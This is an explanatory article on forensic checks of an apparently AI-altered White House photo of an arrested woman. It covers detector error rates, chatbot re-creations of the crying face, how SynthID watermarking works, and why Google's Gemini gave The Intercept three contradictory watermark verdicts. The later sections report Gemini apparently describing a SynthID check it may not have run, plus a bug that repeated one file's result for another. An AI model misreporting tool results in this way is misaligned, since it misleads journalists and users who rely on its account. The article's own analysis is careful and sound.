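A detector's result for a single social media photo is weak evidence, because real photos greatly outnumber fakes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 news photos online have an AI-edited face. A detector that catches 85 percent of these edits and wrongly flags 9 percent of real photos would flag 8 or 9 edited photos and about 89 real ones, so more than nine in ten flagged photos would be real. The 85 and 9 percent rates are Resemble AI's own figures, from different tests.

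The arrest images are a different case because the overlays had already shown that they were one photo with two different faces, so someone must have altered at least one face. If only one was altered, the detector just had to help identify which.

If the White House image is the edited one, the detector flagged an edit and passed a real photo, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.91, or about 0.77. If the Noem image is the edited one, the detector missed an edit and flagged a real photo, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.09, or about 0.014. The result The New York Times got is therefore about 57 times as likely if the White House image is the edited one.

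That figure is probably too high, because it relies on the company's own numbers. Yu and colleagues found that, on average, conventional detectors caught 28 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 12 percent of real photos. With those rates, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 3 to 1. Both calculations also assume that the two verdicts are independent, which is only roughly true for two versions of one photo. Even a ratio of 3 to 1 is useful, though, because an overlay alone can't show which version came first.

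Testing both images also rules out some common causes of false alarms. The head of ZeroGPT told Blachez and colleagues that compression, resizing and blur can make a detector flag a real photo. X had compressed both arrest images, and both had the same blur over the agent's face, so neither compression nor blur explains why the detector flagged only one. The White House image also had lettering, but the signs of manipulation were on Levy Armstrong's face.

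The detector classed the Noem image as real even though somebody had obviously blurred the agent's face. The label evidently means that the software found no convincing sign of a fake, not that the photo was unedited.

### Re-creating the crying face

The following week, Gizmodo tested which chatbots would make the same edit. According to its article *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*, Gemini and ChatGPT both edited the photo to show Levy Armstrong crying, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude declined. Claude replied that it could not "add manipulated emotional expressions to photos of real people". Grok was down at the time, but The New York Times had already used it to make the edit.

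At least three widely available AI tools would turn the calm face into a crying one on request. Somebody at the White House could plausibly have done the same, but this doesn't show that anyone did. Gizmodo wrote that it was unclear which image generator had made the picture.

Gemini and Grok both produced re-creations that closely matched the White House image, so the resemblance doesn't establish which of them, if either, was used. Other tools might match it equally well. Gizmodo did not report how closely its own results matched. Neither outlet reported asking a professional retoucher to attempt the edit by hand, so it is unclear whether a person using Photoshop would have produced something noticeably different.

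The newspaper's journalists also knew what result they wanted, so they could have described the open mouth and tears in detail, or made several versions and kept the closest. Their success shows what the tools can do, but not what instruction the White House's editor might have typed.

Small details would be better evidence of an AI edit than the overall likeness. For example, an AI tool told only to make Armstrong cry might also remove her lipstick and untidy her hair, as in the White House image. The New York Times called its re-creations "nearly identical" to that image but did not mention either detail.

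The refusals Gizmodo got from Copilot and Claude don't rule out either tool. A chatbot may refuse one wording of a request and accept another, and companies change their rules.

### AI or manual retouching

On the day of the arrest, The Washington Post reported that it was unclear whether somebody had used AI or "more traditional photo-editing tools". AFP reported much the same. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert who had overlaid the images for the Post, told CBS News that the edit was probably made with AI, though it was not clear how.

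These statements are compatible, since something can be probable without being clear. The only analysis by Farid that the Post describes is the overlay, which can't identify the software. He doesn't appear to have published a technical reason for thinking AI was used rather than Photoshop. His long experience with manipulated images gives his opinion some weight, but other people can't check it.

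Resemble AI's result also suggests that AI was used, because the company designed the detector to find AI-generated regions, but it is not decisive. The newspaper reported signs of "manipulation", which could include retouching by hand. In an example of a fake in the company's current documentation, *Get Detection Result*, the software names "Splice" as the most likely method. Splicing means joining parts of different pictures, which people did long before AI. If the version available in January also detected splices, it might have flagged a mouth that a retoucher had taken from somebody else's photo.

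A hidden watermark could be more specific about the tool, but The Intercept got inconsistent answers when it checked the image for Google's.

I think AI is still the more likely explanation. Ordinary AI tools produced nearly the same picture on request, whereas a convincing manual edit would have needed a skilled retoucher. The White House had also used AI to add tears to a photo of a congressman six months earlier. The editor may also have combined AI with manual retouching.

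## Why Google's watermark check gave three different answers

On the day of the arrest, The Intercept asked Google's Gemini chatbot three times whether the White House image contained SynthID, the hidden watermark that Google puts into pictures made or edited with its AI tools. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini first said it did, then said the image was an authentic photograph, and finally said Google's AI had not made it. The chatbot, rather than the watermark detector behind it, probably caused the contradictory answers, but Google does not appear to have explained publicly what went wrong.

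### How software hides and finds the mark

An older, simpler kind of watermark shows how software can find a change that people can't see. A greyscale picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels. A program makes a secret list of random +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and adds each number to its pixel's value. Nobody would notice a grey of 140 becoming 141.

To look for the mark, a second program subtracts the picture's average pixel value from every pixel, multiplies each result by the +1 or −1 in the same place on the list, and averages the products. In an unmarked photo, the positive and negative products almost cancel, so their average is usually within about 0.2 of zero. In a marked photo, the average is close to 1 because the program multiplies each change by itself, and 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

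SynthID replaces the fixed list with two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2023. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a copy of a finished picture. The decoder can score any picture without comparing it to an unmarked original, and the system reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold.

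During training, the networks incur a penalty whenever the decoder misses a marked picture or flags an unmarked one. The marked copy also has to look almost the same as the original:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked copy, d measures how different the two look to a person, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The training program also compresses, resizes and otherwise alters the pictures before they reach the decoder, so the networks learn a pattern that survives everyday changes.

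The researchers set the threshold after training, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 10 of every 10,000 unmarked pictures score above it. Gowal and colleagues tested the system at that rate on 10,000 photos altered in 30 ways. The decoder found the mark in 99.98 percent of marked pictures when the strength of the alterations was random, and in 99.72 percent when the alterations were harshest. Laying text or logos over a picture made almost no difference, so the lettering on the White House image should not have hidden a mark.

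Google's own researchers reported these figures for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. The version used in Gemini may perform differently.

Gowal and colleagues also explain how the system can decline to give a verdict. It compares a picture's score with the scores of pictures known to be marked or unmarked. Suppose there are 999 of each kind and the cut-off is 0.01. To test whether the picture could be unmarked, the system counts the unmarked pictures that score at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 1,000. If there are four, the result is 0.005, which is below the cut-off, so the system reports a mark. To test whether the picture could be marked, it does the same calculation with the marked pictures that score as low or lower. For a picture with a middling score, the two results might be 0.031 and 0.021. Both are above the cut-off, so the system can't rule out either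 possibility.

### What a hit or a miss means

If the detector finds SynthID, Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image, according to Google's Gemini help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. The result doesn't show what the AI changed. Somebody could have altered Levy Armstrong's face in Photoshop and asked Gemini only to add the lettering, and the picture could still contain the mark.

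An altered or AI-generated picture can lack Google's SynthID mark. In January 2026, a version of the arrest picture made with ChatGPT or retouched by hand would not have contained the mark. As far as anyone has reported, a version made with Grok would not have contained it either. Google also warns on its help page that a minor edit may not leave a detectable mark, and that the detector may miss the mark after many alterations. On the same page, Google states that a missing mark "means" its AI did not create or edit the image, which is too strong given those warnings.

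A reliable negative result would still be evidence that Google's own tools weren't used. Gowal and colleagues write that Google marks all its AI-generated imagery with SynthID, and their decoder rarely missed the watermark. If the detector properly examined the White House image and found no watermark, somebody probably made the crying face with another company's tool or by hand.

### A chatbot between the user and the detector

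In January 2026 most people could use the detector only through Gemini. Google had added the feature two months earlier, while journalists and other media professionals were still testing a separate verification website. In *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Kohli and Richardson (2025) told users to upload an image and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Gemini would then check for SynthID and "use its own reasoning" to write a response.

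The decoder turns a picture into a score. Gemini, the chatbot, is built on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. To check a picture for a watermark, Gemini has to identify that the question calls for a check, send the right file to the decoder and report the result accurately. It can fail at any of these steps and still write a fluent answer, and the user sees only that answer.

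The feature often worked. In December 2025, Thompson used it for a Lead Stories fact check of a picture that appeared to show Trump leaning on a walker. Gemini answered that the image "contains the SynthID watermark" and that, according to the tool, most or all of the content was edited or generated.

### The Intercept's three tests

For its first test, The Intercept uploaded three files to Gemini: the White House image as downloaded from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and the Noem image. The Intercept included the cropped copy to test Google's claim that SynthID survives such changes. It asked whether SynthID had detected the use of Google's AI.

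Gemini's answer referred to the files by name. According to the answer, "all or part of the first two images" had probably been generated or modified with Google's AI, and technical markers in them indicated the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance". It described the Noem image as apparently the original photograph. The Intercept then reported that the White House had posted an image doctored with Google's AI.

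A few hours later, Google told The Intercept that it didn't think it had an official comment to add. Within minutes, a spokesperson wrote again, saying the company could not replicate the result and asking for the exact files. After The Intercept sent them, the spokesperson asked whether the journalists could get the same result again.

When the journalists repeated the check, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although they had asked for it by name. It called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits only the Noem image. Less than an hour later, the journalists tried again. Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, the image "was not made with Google AI", but that the tool could not tell whether another company's AI had been involved.

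Google repeatedly asked for the exact prompt that had produced the first answer. The Intercept had not saved it but described it as a straightforward request to check for SynthID. It gave Google information about the prompt and the files so the company could look for the exchange in its logs. Katelin Jabbari, a manager of corporate communications at Google, said the company was "trying to understand the discrepancy" and that no one there had been able to reproduce the first result. In her last reported reply, she said she didn't have anything for The Intercept.

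The missing prompt makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test, but Google had the files and could run the detector on them without going through Gemini. Its staff may have done so, but none of the replies that The Intercept quotes includes the detector's own result.

On 24 January The Intercept changed its original story. The headline now says that the White House doctored the photo "with AI", without naming Google, and the text explains that later tests gave different responses. The line under the headline still says that an Intercept analysis "indicated" the use of Google's AI tools. Even "with AI" is stronger than the remaining evidence supports, because the article's only stated reason for thinking the editor had used AI, and not retouched the photo by hand, was Gemini's first answer.

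### Whether the detector contradicted itself

The Intercept considered whether the detector had found a watermark that wasn't there or later tests had missed a real one, and both kinds of error do happen.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector afterwards. Some of those people may not have known that an app had applied AI to their pictures, but the update suggests that at least some of the results were wrong.

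A missed mark is harder to reconcile with The Intercept's tests. Posting a picture on X does not usually destroy SynthID. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found the mark in a fake photo of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, even after people had shared screenshots of it on Reddit and X. The first test had also supposedly found the mark in both the White House file and the cropped copy. If the mark was there then, the same file must still have contained it that evening.

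Neither error explains why the answer changed. A decoder with fixed settings normally gives the same file the same score. If some feature of the White House image had caused an error in the first test, it should have caused the same error in the last one, and Google's staff should have been able to reproduce it from the same files. The decoder is easier to update than the encoder, as Gowal and colleagues explain, so Google could have changed it between the tests, but nobody has reported that it did.

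The published error rates also make it unlikely that the detector itself gave contradictory results. This holds even if two checks of the same file are assumed to be independent, which makes a contradiction more likely. At the rates Gowal and colleagues report for the harshest alterations, the probability of a positive result followed by a negative one is 0.9972 × 0.0028, or about 0.3 percent, if the picture is marked, and 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1 percent, if it is unmarked. Even if Gemini misreported only one check in 50, a chatbot error would be a more likely cause than either.

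Both kinds of failure could have occurred together if the score was borderline. The detector might have returned an unclear result each time, which Gemini reported as "likely" in one answer and "not made with Google AI" in another. Google lists small edits among the reasons for an unclear result, and this edit covered only part of the picture. But in that case, one might expect Google's staff to have gotten a positive answer at least once, and apparently they never did.

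### Whether Gemini reported a check it had not run

In its second answer, Gemini responded to a request for a SynthID check without reporting one. It claimed to rely on a detector result only in the other two answers. The second answer also described the wrong face, so it is poor evidence about the White House image. The Noem image may still have been in the conversation, or Gemini may have written the description without properly considering the picture.

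The first of those contains claims that no watermark detector could have supplied. The decoder has no record of a picture before an edit, so it can't detect that somebody altered "the subject's appearance". It can't identify an original either, since a photo without SynthID may still be a fake. Gemini probably reached both conclusions by comparing the pictures. The Intercept had given it both the calm face and the crying face, along with a question that mentioned SynthID and Google's AI. A language model could easily produce a plausible story about Google watermarks from that material, whether or not a detector had found any.

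This explanation fits the failed attempts to repeat the result. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question about the same files can produce an invented finding once and not again.

The phrase "all or part" is some evidence that Gemini was reporting a real positive result in the first test, because it closely matches how Google's help page defines one. But the phrase may equally have come from Google's instructions for the feature, and The Intercept reports no other sign that the detector ran during that test.

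The last answer could also be unreliable, since it came from the same chatbot. It is more credible mainly because it agrees with Google's failure to get a positive result. Google had an interest in showing that its tool was not involved, but also that its watermark worked, which a confirmed detection would have shown.

The first answer was probably a chatbot error, and the White House image probably has no SynthID mark that the detector can find. Google could make this much more certain by publishing the decoder's result for the file.

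### The mix-up that Lead Stories found

In July 2026 Lead Stories found that Gemini was mixing up the results for different files. Schenk's *Warning* says that when the site's staff checked a video, Gemini first reported that it contained SynthID and then, in later chats, that it did not. The Intercept had seen the same kind of reversal.

To find the cause, Schenk had Gemini generate a picture of a confused robot and took a phone photo of a confused fact-checker. He also made a short video of each. He then opened four chats. In two of them, he uploaded a real file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded an AI-generated one and asked again. In the other two, he reversed the order. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second.

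Other Lead Stories staff got the same result with different files, even when a photo came first and a video second. Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a graphic indicating that it was contacting a detection tool, so the problem seemed to be in how Gemini handled the results. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and Schenk found that the fix appeared to work.

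The bug does not easily explain The Intercept's first test. If Gemini had repeated one result for all three files, it should have reported Google's AI in the Noem image too, but it identified that image as the original. The bug can't explain why the first file tested positive, though it could explain why the cropped copy got the same result as the full White House image. In that case, the copy adds nothing to the evidence.

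The comparison is not exact, because Schenk uploaded files one after another and asked about each, while Gemini gave The Intercept a single answer about three files. According to Google's current help page, users can check only one file at a time. If the same limit applied in January, Gemini may have checked one file, or none, and generated the rest of its answer without checking.

The bug fits the later answers better, but only under certain conditions. If The Intercept had continued in the original chat, Gemini should have repeated the positive result. If the journalists opened a new chat and uploaded the Noem image first, Gemini could have repeated its negative result for that image when it checked the White House image. The description of Levy Armstrong as stoic is a hint that the calm picture was present. The Intercept does not say whether it started a new chat for each test or in what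 order it uploaded files. Nobody has shown that the bug existed in January either.

If the bug did produce the last answer, that answer isn't evidence about the White House image. Google's own attempts would then be the main evidence that the image has no watermark, and they are useful only if its staff tested the file in a fresh chat or ran the detector directly.

### What has changed since January

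In May 2026, Google announced that it was extending SynthID verification to its search engine and the Chrome browser (Google, 2026). Users can start a check from Search features such as Lens and Circle to Search (Quartz, 2026). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google fully released the detector to the public in October. A standalone detector avoids the main weakness in The Intercept's tests because it doesn't rely on a chatbot to run the check or describe the result.

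Nvidia adopted Google's watermark, SynthID, in 2025, and OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao followed in May 2026. OpenAI announced on 19 May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. It released a public checker at the same time and extended both the watermark and the checker to audio in July.

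OpenAI's checker and Gemini each recognise only their own company's content, so someone investigating a picture may need both. Romero reports that Google's standalone detector will cover models beyond Google's own and those of its initial partners, with support for Apple's models due "soon".

OpenAI is also more cautious about negative results than Google's help page is. If its checker finds no signals, OpenAI draws no firm conclusion about whether the image came from its tools, because the signals can disappear.

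None of this would show whether somebody used ChatGPT to make the White House image. Gizmodo found that ChatGPT would make such an edit, but the picture appeared four months before OpenAI adopted SynthID. EBU Spotlight notes that OpenAI's checker can't find a watermark in images made before the company began adding it. OpenAI had been attaching origin information to its image files since 2024, but that information is stored alongside the picture and is often lost when people upload or download it.

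A mark from Google's tools should still be detectable today because, as Gowal and colleagues explain, newer detectors have to recognise old versions of the watermark once marked pictures are in circulation. Anyone with the file that The Intercept downloaded from X could run it through the standalone detector. If the detector clearly found the watermark, the picture probably passed through a Google AI tool. A clear negative result would make that much less likely, but wouldn't rule out Grok, ChatGPT or Photoshop. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a retest.
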